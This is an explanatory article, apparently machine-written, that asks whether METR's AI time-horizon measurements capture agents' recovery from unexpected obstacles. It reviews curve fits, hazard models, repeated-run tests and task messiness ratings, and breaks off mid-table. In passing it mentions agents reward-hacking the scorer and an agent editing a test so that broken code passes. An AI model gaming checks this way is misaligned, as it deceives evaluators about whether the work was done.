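# Do AI time-horizon measurements capture recovery from unexpected obstacles?

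## What a time horizon measures, and what counts as recovery

A time horizon measures an AI agent's ability in human working time. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line and a file system, and a program (the scaffold) that feeds the result of each action back to the model until the job ends. If an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. On METR's chart, the horizon of the best models doubles every few months, and forecasters use this trend to estimate when AI systems will carry out long projects without help.

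Long projects rarely go to plan. A file is missing, an early assumption proves false, or a repair breaks something else, and whoever is doing the work has to notice and change course. A forecast that extends METR's trend to month-long projects assumes that an agent with a long time horizon can recover from such problems. That may be true, since it is hard to see how anyone could finish a long task otherwise. But an agent might also reach a long horizon by executing routine steps reliably on tasks where little goes wrong.

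### From timed people to a fitted curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method. It has four steps.

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, attempt a fixed set of tasks (the task suite) against the clock. Each timed attempt is a human baseline. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful baselines as the length of the task.
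2. The agent attempts the same tasks alone, several times each. The 2025 paper used about eight runs per task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries new values, gives six.
3. An automatic scorer turns each run into a pass or a fail. Where a task has a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance. Reviewers also check runs that look like reward hacks, in which the agent exploits the scorer instead of doing the job, and correct their scores.
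4. METR fits a logistic curve to the passes and fails.

The curve has the form

$$p = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is its 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the two logarithms cancel and *p* is 0.5. The fit consists of finding the *h* and *β* that best match the agent's results.

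For a hypothetical agent with *h* = 120 minutes and *β* = 0.6, using base-2 logarithms, each doubling of task length lowers the argument of σ by 0.6. The agent's chance of success is σ(1.2), or 77%, on a 30-minute task, which is two doublings below the horizon, and σ(−1.2), or 23%, on an eight-hour task, which is two doublings above it. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. Thomas Kwa pointed out in a later note for METR that better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon.

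The curve hides large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first suite. METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% chance at a given length mostly reflects which tasks of that length the agent can do at all.

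Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the time horizon in general form. Let *p(t)* be an agent's average success rate on tasks of human length *t*, drawn from some distribution of tasks. The horizon at success level *q* is the length at which *p(t)* equals *q*. Because the horizon depends on this distribution, it can only reflect the obstacles that tasks from the distribution contain.

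Three of the 170 tasks in the first suite, TH1, show its range. In *find_shell_script*, which takes a person three seconds, the agent picks the shell script from a list of four file names, a single step with nothing to recover from. In *munge_data*, which takes a person 56 minutes, the agent writes a Python script to convert data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. It will probably guess some rule wrong, but it can run the script on the examples and see the mismatch. In *cuda_backtesting*, which takes a person eight hours, the agent writes code for a graphics processor to speed up a tool for testing trades on past data, aiming to make it thirty times faster with all functions intact. The agent may run into crashes, reach dead ends where the code runs but is too slow, or produce a fast version that computes slightly wrong results.

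### What the human minutes contain

A human baseline covers everything a person did between starting the task and finishing it. If an engineer spends twenty minutes on a wrong theory about a bug, those twenty minutes count toward the task's length. So the baseline includes time spent on obstacles, but you can't tell from the total how much went to them and how much went to reading, waiting and routine work.

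METR computes task lengths only from successful human attempts, so the lengths reflect only the obstacles that people got past. On the longer tasks of TH1, Kwa and colleagues collected 558 baselines, of which 286 succeeded, so excluding failures removes almost half the attempts. The exclusion hardly matters on the very short tasks, where 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. Suppose three engineers finish a task in 40, 60 and 90 minutes and a fourth gives up after three hours. The geometric mean of the three successes is 60 minutes, so METR would record a one-hour task, and whatever stopped the fourth engineer would not affect that figure.

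Kwa said failed human attempts were dropped because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. He also conceded that measured task lengths would rise if METR treated a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, recomputed the horizons in November 2026 in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that considering failed human attempts raises them by 28–47%. The agents' results are the same in both calculations, but the tasks are counted as longer.

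METR counts an agent's run as a failure when an obstacle defeats it, which lowers the horizon, but leaves a person's failed attempt out of its estimate of how long the task takes. If a trap stops three engineers out of four, and the fourth happens to avoid it and finishes in 50 minutes, the result is a "50-minute task" that agents mostly fail. This makes agents look worse relative to people than they are, and it means the horizon doesn't compare how well the two recover.

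Agents and human baseliners can be compared directly by finding the longest tasks on which an agent is still more reliable than the humans. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* does this with METR's data and finds a doubling time of 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. That result depends heavily on the assumption that baseliners failed because the tasks were too hard for them. If many failed for the unrelated reasons Kwa describes, human reliability on long tasks is higher than measured, and agents have overtaken humans less than it seems.

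Many tasks have no usable human completion time. METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026 (TH1.1), and according to Nguyen and Fithian, an expert estimated the length of 29% of them because there were too few successful human baselines or none. Baselines are scarcest for the longest tasks. METR had them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. An expert estimating a task's length can allow for some trouble in general, but can't account for specific problems that only appear when someone attempts the task.

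Time horizons also depend on whose completion times define a task's length. METR's baseliners start each task without prior context, as a freelancer or new hire would. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of real changes to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix the issues than the people who maintain the code. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict and were lower than the maintainers' times would predict. The contractors presumably spent much of the extra time finding out things a maintainer already knows, such as where a function is, which test always fails, or what breaks if you change the configuration. Some of these would surprise a newcomer, so a two-hour task in METR's sense may contain real obstacles for a newcomer but be a routine fifteen-minute job for a maintainer. An agent that completes it has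 shown that it can work in unfamiliar code, but not that it can cope with problems that would surprise an expert.

### Current values and how far to trust them

The hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. METR rejects the common reading that they measure how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and running for two days does not show that an agent has a two-day horizon. Completing many short tasks does not show a long horizon either. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

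The table gives the 50% horizons, in minutes, that METR published in January 2026 for five models on both suites. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

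On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure behind its measurements, so its later values for these models may differ from those in the table. Newer models have longer time horizons. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but the journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the interval around that figure runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and an upper limit is hard to estimate without enough tasks that the model fails. METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that a successor suite, TH2, followed in November 2026, with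 tasks far longer than those in the original suite.

The doubling time depends on the start date. METR gives 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The last two figures come from TH1.1. TH1 gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so changing the tasks alone shortened the measured doubling times by about a fifth. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure but none for the 89-day figure.

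The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. When ErnestScribbler propagated the uncertainty in human times through the calculation, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, measured at 4 hours 49 minutes on TH1, was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For much of 2025, the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* noted that the suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The growth rate could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the long tasks would then be longer than their ratings. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

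Equal steps on the chart may not be equal steps in ability, either. Nguyen and Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI systems varies with the time humans take, without assuming a particular shape for the relation. Difficulty rose with length over most of the range but stayed nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. It therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. What people do with the extra time on a 30-minute task seems to add little that AI systems find hard. If people spent the extra minutes mostly on obstacles, we would expect the longer tasks in that range to be clearly harder for agents, unless agents are already good at handling obstacles of that size.

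### Kinds of obstacle

Whether a time horizon "includes recovery" depends on which obstacles we want an agent to recover from. Broadly, an obstacle is anything that makes the agent's current plan fail. Recovery means noticing the obstacle, changing the plan and still completing the task within its rules. An agent that reports that its program crashed and then stops has not recovered, nor has one that edits the test so that broken code passes.

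The most familiar obstacle in programming is a mistake by the agent that triggers an error message. For example, the agent misspells the name of a function, the program halts, and the error message gives the line. Noticing the mistake takes no effort, so the agent only has to read the message, find the cause and avoid trying the same thing again.

A silent error is also the agent's own mistake, but nothing reveals it. For example, an agent might read the date 03/04 as 3 April when it means 4 March. The script still runs, the output looks plausible, and every later step builds on the mistake. To recover, the agent has to doubt work that seems finished and check it without being asked.

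External surprises come from the environment. For example, a colleague overwrites a file halfway through the job, an online service stops responding, or the instructions refer to a column that the database does not have. Even if the agent has made no mistakes, its understanding of the situation is now wrong, and it may have to depart from its instructions.

An agent cannot fully recover from some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a dataset or sending a message to a customer. Handling these mistakes well mainly means seeing them coming and, if they happen, limiting the damage and saying what happened. An irreversible mistake is worst when it is also silent.

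### Two readings of the same number

Time horizons arguably include recovery, since long tasks tend to require it. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent cannot pass such a task by following a plan made at the start. Scoring is also based on the end result, so a run with an unrepaired serious error normally fails. After reading transcripts of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues listed a greater ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons horizons had grown. On this reading, a separate test of recovery would mostly repeat what the horizon already measures.

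Long tasks require people to recover from setbacks, but this doesn't show that they require as much recovery from agents. According to METR's page, agents are faster than people largely because they take fewer actions. They often write in one go what a person builds up by trial and error, and they need to look up less. A task that takes a person eight hours, with many setbacks, may take an agent an hour with hardly any. A time horizon could therefore double because agents repair more of their errors or because they make fewer.

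The opposing view is that the tasks are too tidy for the horizon to reveal much about recovery. METR concedes much of this. Its tasks are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check, and METR calls them much "cleaner" than most paid work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin bases part of his critique on differences that METR itself listed: automatic scoring, no other agents to deal with, few tight limits on resources, and very few tasks that punish mistakes. The lack of punishing tasks removes most irreversible mistakes from the test, and the absence of other agents removes a common source of external surprises. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that this tidiness is a selection effect, because benchmarks need outcomes that a machine can judge, which favours clear-cut tasks over the messiness of real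 work.

Even hard tasks can be tidy in this sense. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus described a task that takes human experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. It involves writing code that processes payments and catches duplicates across time zones and currencies. The task has many edge cases, and a programmer in a company might learn of half of them from customer complaints. The agent can read about them in a 3,000-word specification before it starts, so the task is long and intricate but may not hold many surprises.

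An agent can still make mistakes on a tidy task, and over several hours of work it usually will, because a clear specification doesn't prevent a wrong guess about the cause of a bug. Tidiness mainly removes problems that come from outside and problems that can't be undone. Silent errors count against an agent if the scorer catches them, but a precise target and runnable examples also give the agent an unusually good chance of finding them first. Rare surprises barely affect the measurement. Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, and warned that with less varied tasks METR could miss the type that an AI system fails on in actual use.

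METR's pass/fail data cannot settle the dispute, because agents that differ greatly in their ability to recover can have the same time horizon. For example, two agents could each pass half of all two-hour tasks. The first makes a serious error in 60% of its runs and repairs a sixth of those errors, so it passes 40% of runs cleanly and another 10% after a repair. The second makes a serious error in every run and repairs half of them. If someone damaged the workspace before each run, and each agent repaired that damage as often as it repairs its own errors and then did the task as before, the first agent would pass about 8% of its runs and the second 25%.

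## Mathematical models of success and task length

A short calculation seems to show that an agent must be able to recover to have a long horizon. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the result. The chance of a flawless run is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. To succeed in half its runs without correcting any errors, the agent would need 99.93% accuracy per step, or about one error in 1,400 steps.

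But an agent with 99% accuracy per step, which makes ten errors in an average run, also passes half its runs if it repairs about 93% of those errors. So a successful agent must be extremely accurate or good at repair, and the calculation can't show which. The answer also depends heavily on the number of steps, which METR doesn't count and which is usually smaller for agents than for people. If an agent needs only 100 steps for the same task, 99.3% accuracy per step is enough for a 50% chance, so success is much weaker evidence that it recovers from errors. Experiments on pure execution, with nothing to discover or repair, can measure accuracy per step directly.

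### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned the chain of steps into a model of METR's data. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, assumed that an agent has a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of task length that a run fails, given that it has not failed yet. If it is constant, success falls exponentially with task length:

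$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here *t* is the task's length in human time and *h* is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-day horizon has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task but only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, even if it works for two days.

Ord found that exponential curves fitted METR's results about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one fewer parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that agents rarely recover from a failed subtask, because success falls exponentially with task length if a task is a series of subtasks and failing any of them fails the whole. He called the results merely suggestive and asked for a formal statistical comparison.

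If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, so the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six across models, so measured success falls more gradually with task length than it would under a constant hazard.

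Human results depart further from the model. Ord read off METR's chart that people succeeded on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would succeed on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also suggested that the curve could fall slowly because it pools people of different ability. As tasks get longer, more of the successes come from the more able people, whose success rate falls slowly.

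### Mixed difficulty or a falling hazard

The same pooling can happen with tasks, as Ord pointed out in a footnote. Suppose that, for some agent, half the tasks of every length have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of eight hours. Each task has a constant hazard. Averaged over both kinds of task, the agent's 80% horizon is 20 minutes and its 50% horizon is 91 minutes, a ratio of 4.5, in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues measured. The agent fails many short tasks and passes some long ones because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and its ability to recover plays no part in the result.

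Tasks of equal length seem to differ a lot in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model that gives each task its own difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but 0.8 minutes for a task drawn at random from those of a given length, because the hard tasks lower the average success rate. METR had reported 15 minutes.

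METR staff disputed the size of this gap in the comments. They said their fit already pools all tasks of a given length, so it is closer to the random-task figure than Moss had assumed. Moss accepted that he had been wrong to describe METR's horizon as the one for average tasks. A statistician who works with METR said Moss had included tasks whose length was only an expert's guess, so errors in the guesses counted as differences in difficulty. The statistician's own model, limited to tasks with human baselines, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent agents. How much difficulty varies among tasks of equal length is therefore uncertain, but both sides agree that it does vary, and this variation alone flattens the curve.

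The curve would also be flatter if the hazard fell during a task. An agent might misread the instructions in the first few minutes and be doomed from then on, or understand them and have a fairly safe run. The standard way to model this is the Weibull distribution, which adds a shape parameter *k* to Ord's formula:

$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

When *k* is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The ratios between the two horizons, which range from four to six, correspond to values of *k* from about 0.8 down to 0.6.

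Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after seeing Weibull fits to METR's data. *k* was significantly below 1 for every AI model. It clustered around 0.6 and hardly changed over the years, so horizons grew because the hazard fell by the same factor at every point in a task. For people, *k* was about 0.37. The table applies the formula to three agents with the same 50% horizon.

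| Task length | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 times the horizon | 0.002% | 3% | 14% |

With the 50% horizon fixed, a low *k* means more success on long tasks but more failures on short ones, and Ord noted that it isn't clearly better or worse overall. A worker who repairs mistakes should do well on long tasks, but a low *k* alone doesn't establish recovery. The choice of formula matters most for high reliability. According to Ord, the 99% horizon under the Weibull curve is a twentieth of that under METR's logistic curve, and the data aren't enough to determine which curve is right.

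The Weibull fits also don't show whether the hazard falls within tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that a curve of success against task length depends on both how the hazard changes during a task and how tasks differ from each other. If the 50% horizon is more than four times the 80% horizon, a logistic curve like METR's is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within every task. Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty and fitted a single Weibull curve to the results. The fitted shape was 0.53, which would indicate a steeply falling hazard under Ord's reasoning. The same problem affects the low human *k*, where people differ as well as tasks.

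### What repeated runs add

METR runs each agent several times on each task, and the agreement between runs provides information that the curve doesn't. If a task has a constant hazard, two runs both succeed as often as one run would on a task twice as long. The length at which both runs succeed half the time, which we can call the two-run horizon, should therefore be half the ordinary horizon. This remains true when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. A rising hazard makes the two-run horizon longer than half the ordinary horizon, and a falling hazard makes it shorter.

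Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model for which the data clearly pointed to a falling hazard. For GPT-5 on the TH1.1 suite, Zhao's fit gives an ordinary horizon of 241 minutes and a two-run horizon of about 175 minutes, well above the 120 minutes that a constant hazard predicts. The results pointed to a rising hazard for the five strongest models on the older TH1 suite and for nine of the ten strongest on TH1.1. But when Zhao used only the TH1.1 tasks with timed human baselines, none of the ten gave a clear result in either direction.

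Runs might also agree for other reasons, such as sharing a faulty server when launched together, so Zhao repeated the test with runs started at different times. The results still indicated a rising hazard for all five models on TH1, but for only three of the five that could be tested on TH1.1. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao states that AI assistants carried out much of the mathematics and wrote the code. The two-run rule is easy to verify by hand, but the estimates need an independent check. Zhao cites one analysis of the same data that is consistent with them. Merlet Echavarría found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

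A rising hazard could mean that errors compound, with an early mistake making later ones more likely or harder to undo. That would be evidence against good recovery. But the same pattern appears if long tasks are harder than expected from the time humans take. Reading the result as a change during the task assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is like a one-hour task. METR's data can't test this assumption because each task comes in only one length. Zhao proposes running agents on successively longer portions of the same task and deliberately inserting errors.

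Nguyen and Fithian noticed the agreement between runs too. If runs were independent and length alone set the chance of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were. This counts against the idea that random mishaps during a run decide the outcome, because they would make an agent pass a task one time and fail it the next. Many failures seem to depend on the combination of agent and task. Either the agent lacks a skill that the task needs, or the task contains an obstacle that stops the agent every time. Only the second is a failure of recovery, and pass/fail results look the same in both cases.

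### Why a horizon cannot identify recovery

Even if we knew the exact curve and every task had a constant hazard, we couldn't tell how well the agent recovers. An illustrative model, not fitted to METR's data, shows why.

Let obstacles arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour of task length. The agent overcomes each one with probability *r*. A run fails if the agent meets an obstacle that it doesn't overcome, and succeeds otherwise. Fatal obstacles then arrive at a rate of λ(1 − *r*) per hour, and the chance of meeting none of them in a task of length *t* is

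$$p = e^{-\lambda(1-r)t}$$

Setting *p* to 0.5 gives a 50% horizon of ln 2 / (λ(1 − *r*)). Success rates depend on λ and *r* only through the product λ(1 − *r*), so no number of pass/fail results can separate the two. For example, a hypothetical agent A that often runs into trouble but usually recovers could have the same horizon as an agent B that rarely runs into trouble but recovers only half the time.

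| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles per hour (λ) | 2 | 0.4 |
| Share overcome (*r*) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Fatal obstacles per hour | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% horizon | 3.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 50% horizon with two more surprises per hour | 1.7 hours | 0.6 hours |

The agents also have the same 80% horizon and the same success rate at every other task length, and repeated runs don't distinguish them. Their results differ only in a less orderly setting. If external surprises add two obstacles per hour, A meets four per hour and fails to overcome an average of 0.4, which halves its horizon. B meets 2.4 per hour and fails to overcome an average of 1.2, which cuts its horizon by five-sixths.

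This also undermines Ord's inference that a half-life indicates poor recovery. Agent A has an exactly constant hazard, yet it overcomes nine obstacles out of ten. A constant hazard only requires that the obstacles an agent fails to overcome arrive at a steady rate, however many others it overcomes.

Growth in horizons is just as ambiguous, because METR's chart would show the same doubling for different kinds of improvement. Suppose a new version of agent A has a horizon of 6.9 hours, twice the old one. If its developers achieved this by halving the number of obstacles it runs into, its horizon with two extra surprises per hour rises from 1.7 to 2.3 hours. If they achieved it by getting the agent to overcome 95% of obstacles, its horizon with the extra surprises doubles to 3.5 hours.

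Transcripts could distinguish the two agents. On tasks of 3.5 hours, A's successful runs contain about six recoveries on average, whereas half of B's contain none. An experiment that deliberately adds obstacles and measures how far the success rate falls could also distinguish them.

The model makes strong assumptions. It treats obstacles as independent, so an early mistake never makes a later one more likely. Obstacles arise at a constant rate throughout the task, and the agent overcomes a constant share of them. Every obstacle it doesn't overcome is fatal, and lack of skill causes failures only through obstacles. The unanimous runs in METR's data already conflict with this model. The most doubtful assumption for the comparison is that an agent overcomes the new surprises as often as the old obstacles. If A's 90% comes mostly from typing errors that produce a clear error message, and A overcomes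 only half of the external surprises, then it faces 1.2 fatal obstacles per hour in the less orderly setting, the same as B, and its horizon there is also 0.6 hours. Anyone measuring a recovery rate would therefore have to specify the kind of obstacle.

### How modelling choices change the curve

Some of the curve's flatness comes from the way METR fits it. In March 2026 METR published a note by Alexander Barry, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which tested the fit against several alternatives. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, where the logistic curve predicts near-certain success. These failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

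Barry showed the effect by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this change can only add successes, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The ratio between the two horizons fell from about ten to about four, so much of the model's apparent strength on long tasks came from failures on short ones. An analyst who read the flat curve as a sign of recovery would have been misled by those failures.

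Errors in the recorded task lengths flatten the curve too. Barry estimated that 80% of single human baselines fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some tasks recorded as long are actually short, so agents pass them more often than they would pass tasks that really are long. Barry's rough correction for this noise cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by about a third, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%. He could not rule out a cut to the 50% horizon as small as zero or as large as 60%.

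Barry also tested how well each kind of curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Weibull and logistic curves did about equally well, as Ord had concluded. A logistic curve with the same steepness for all models predicted best. METR's data therefore give little reason to believe that one agent's success falls off more slowly with task length than another's, after allowing for their different horizons. If newer agents have become better at recovery in a way that changes the shape of the curve, the data are too noisy to show it. Better recovery that lowered the hazard evenly would show up only as a longer horizon, like any other improvement.

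A few tasks can move the horizon by hours. When Barry removed METR's public tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of eight-hour machine-learning tasks. On four of these, success rates rose from 0–50% with Opus 4.5 to 86–100% with Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. The tasks involve optimisation, such as making a program faster or a model more accurate. An agent doing such work can usually measure whether a change has helped, so it soon notices its mistakes. Success on these tasks shows that an agent can persist when it gets this feedback, but is weaker evidence that it can recover from errors it gets no sign of.

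### Difficulty against human time

Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory in their October 2026 re-estimate. This method from educational testing uses students' right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together. Here the questions are the 228 tasks and the students are the 26 AI models. Each task's difficulty is the sum of a part that depends on how long the task takes humans and random deviations for the task and for its group of similar tasks. The part that depends on length follows a spline, a flexible smooth curve, which is the same for all models. The re-estimate found that difficulty for AI systems was nearly the same across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

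This fitted better than a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted results on held-out tasks better than the shared-steepness logistic curve did, on all 12 measures of accuracy they used. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which fall in the flat stretch. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

The flat stretch is hard to reconcile with obstacles that arrive at a fixed rate per human minute. A 30-minute task would then contain 15 times as many fatal obstacles as a 2-minute task, and an agent that passes 95% of 2-minute tasks would pass only 46% of 30-minute tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found nothing like this drop. Difficulty rises again beyond 30 minutes, but the fit doesn't show whether longer tasks contain more obstacles, need rarer skills or require the agent to keep track of more.

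Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each AI system an ability score that doesn't refer to human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the model's own horizons do. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's straight-line fit may be estimating general ability on the task suite and expressing it in hours. A general ability score can rise with anything that helps an agent pass the tasks, including knowing programming libraries, reasoning well and fixing mistakes.

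The re-estimate does not support extending the curve to projects of weeks or months. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect difficulty to keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If difficulty levelled off again over some range of task lengths, horizons would jump with little gain in ability, while a steep rise would slow their growth even as agents improved.

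## Ratings of the test tasks for messiness

We can't tell from pass/fail results how well agents recover from obstacles, but we can check how many obstacles the tasks contain. If METR's tasks contain few surprises, we learn little from a time horizon about how agents cope with them, whatever curve we fit to the results. METR looked into this in 2025 by rating its tasks for messiness, a rough measure of how many untidy features of hard real-world work a task has.

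Kwa and colleagues listed 16 such features, which they called messiness factors. They chose features that they expected to make real work harder than their test tasks and to affect how well AI agents perform. Two contractors and a researcher marked whether each factor was present in each task from HCAST and RE-Bench, METR's two collections of longer tasks. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present, from 0 to 16.

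### The sixteen factors

The table shortens METR's definitions. It also groups together the nine factors that can create an obstacle or make one harder to notice or undo, a grouping that is not METR's.

| Bears on | Factor | A task has it if |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Dynamic environment | the surroundings change in ways that matter, even when the agent does nothing |
| Obstacles | Suboptimal behaviour exploited | a rival agent or program takes advantage of weak play |
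| Obstacles | Novel situation | an unusual constraint or property causes much of the difficulty |
| Obstacles | Information seeking required | the agent must find out things it could not know in advance |
| Obstacles | Difficult counterfactuals | it is hard to tell whether an effect came from the agent's own actions |
| Obstacles | No provided verification | the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer |
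| Obstacles | Not easily resettable | the agent cannot easily return to the starting state |
| Obstacles | Irreversible mistake available | a weaker member of the profession has more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score in the first half of the work |
| Obstacles | Resource limited | success depends on careful use of something that runs out, such as a fixed number of guesses |
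| Scoring and coordination | Not purely automatic scoring | a program alone does not settle the score |
| Scoring and coordination | Non-explicit scoring description | the agent doesn't know exactly what counts, which leaves the best course uncertain |
| Scoring and coordination | Implicit generalisation required | the result must serve a purpose that the instructions don't spell out, and the scoring checks this |
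| Scoring and coordination | Real-time coordination | the agent must work with others or steer several processes at once |
| Other | Real-life source | the task represents or comes from real work, and its designers did not simplify it |
| Other | Self-modification required | the agent must change its own code or build itself a tool |
| Other | Self-improvement required | the agent must make itself permanently better at many kinds of task |

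A rival program or a changing environment can create an obstacle. Missing checks and unclear cause and effect make obstacles harder to notice, and scarce resources or a workspace that is hard to reset make them harder to undo. The scoring factors mostly concern what the agent should aim for, and an unclear goal makes a task harder without necessarily creating an obstacle.

None of the 16 factors measures surprises. The closest is the dynamic environment, but it applies only if the environment changes over a significant part of the task. A price feed that updates every second qualifies, even though an agent can expect the updates. If a colleague overwrites one file halfway through, that probably isn't enough. No factor is specific to false statements in the instructions either. Raters could count such a statement as a novel situation if it caused much of the difficulty, but otherwise a task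 could include one and still score zero.

### How messy the tasks are

Tasks in METR's first suite had an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the paper.

The task *munge_data*, the 56-minute data conversion described earlier, shows what a typical score means. It gets one point for its real-life source, because it is a realistic job, and another for information seeking, because the agent has to work out the conversion rules from example files. It might get a third for being a novel situation, since a client would normally state those rules. It might also get a point because a script that only reproduced the examples would miss the purpose of the task, but only if the scorer checks for this. Otherwise the task is tidy, because nothing changes while the agent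 works, and the agent can restore the original files at any time and check its script against the examples.

Suppose instead that a company asks an engineer to move its customer records from an old billing system to a new one while staff keep taking orders. The core of the work is again a script that converts data. But the records change during the job, and once orders have gone into the new system, restoring the backup would erase those orders. If an invoice comes out wrong, the cause may be the script or a clerk's typing mistake. The engineer has to discover the old system's quirks, has no ready-made test of whether the move worked, and must coordinate with the sales staff. Managers will judge the result by standards they have only partly written down. The job may also involve a scarce resource, a likely irreversible mistake or a novel situation, depending on the details.

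| Factors | *munge_data* | Live migration |
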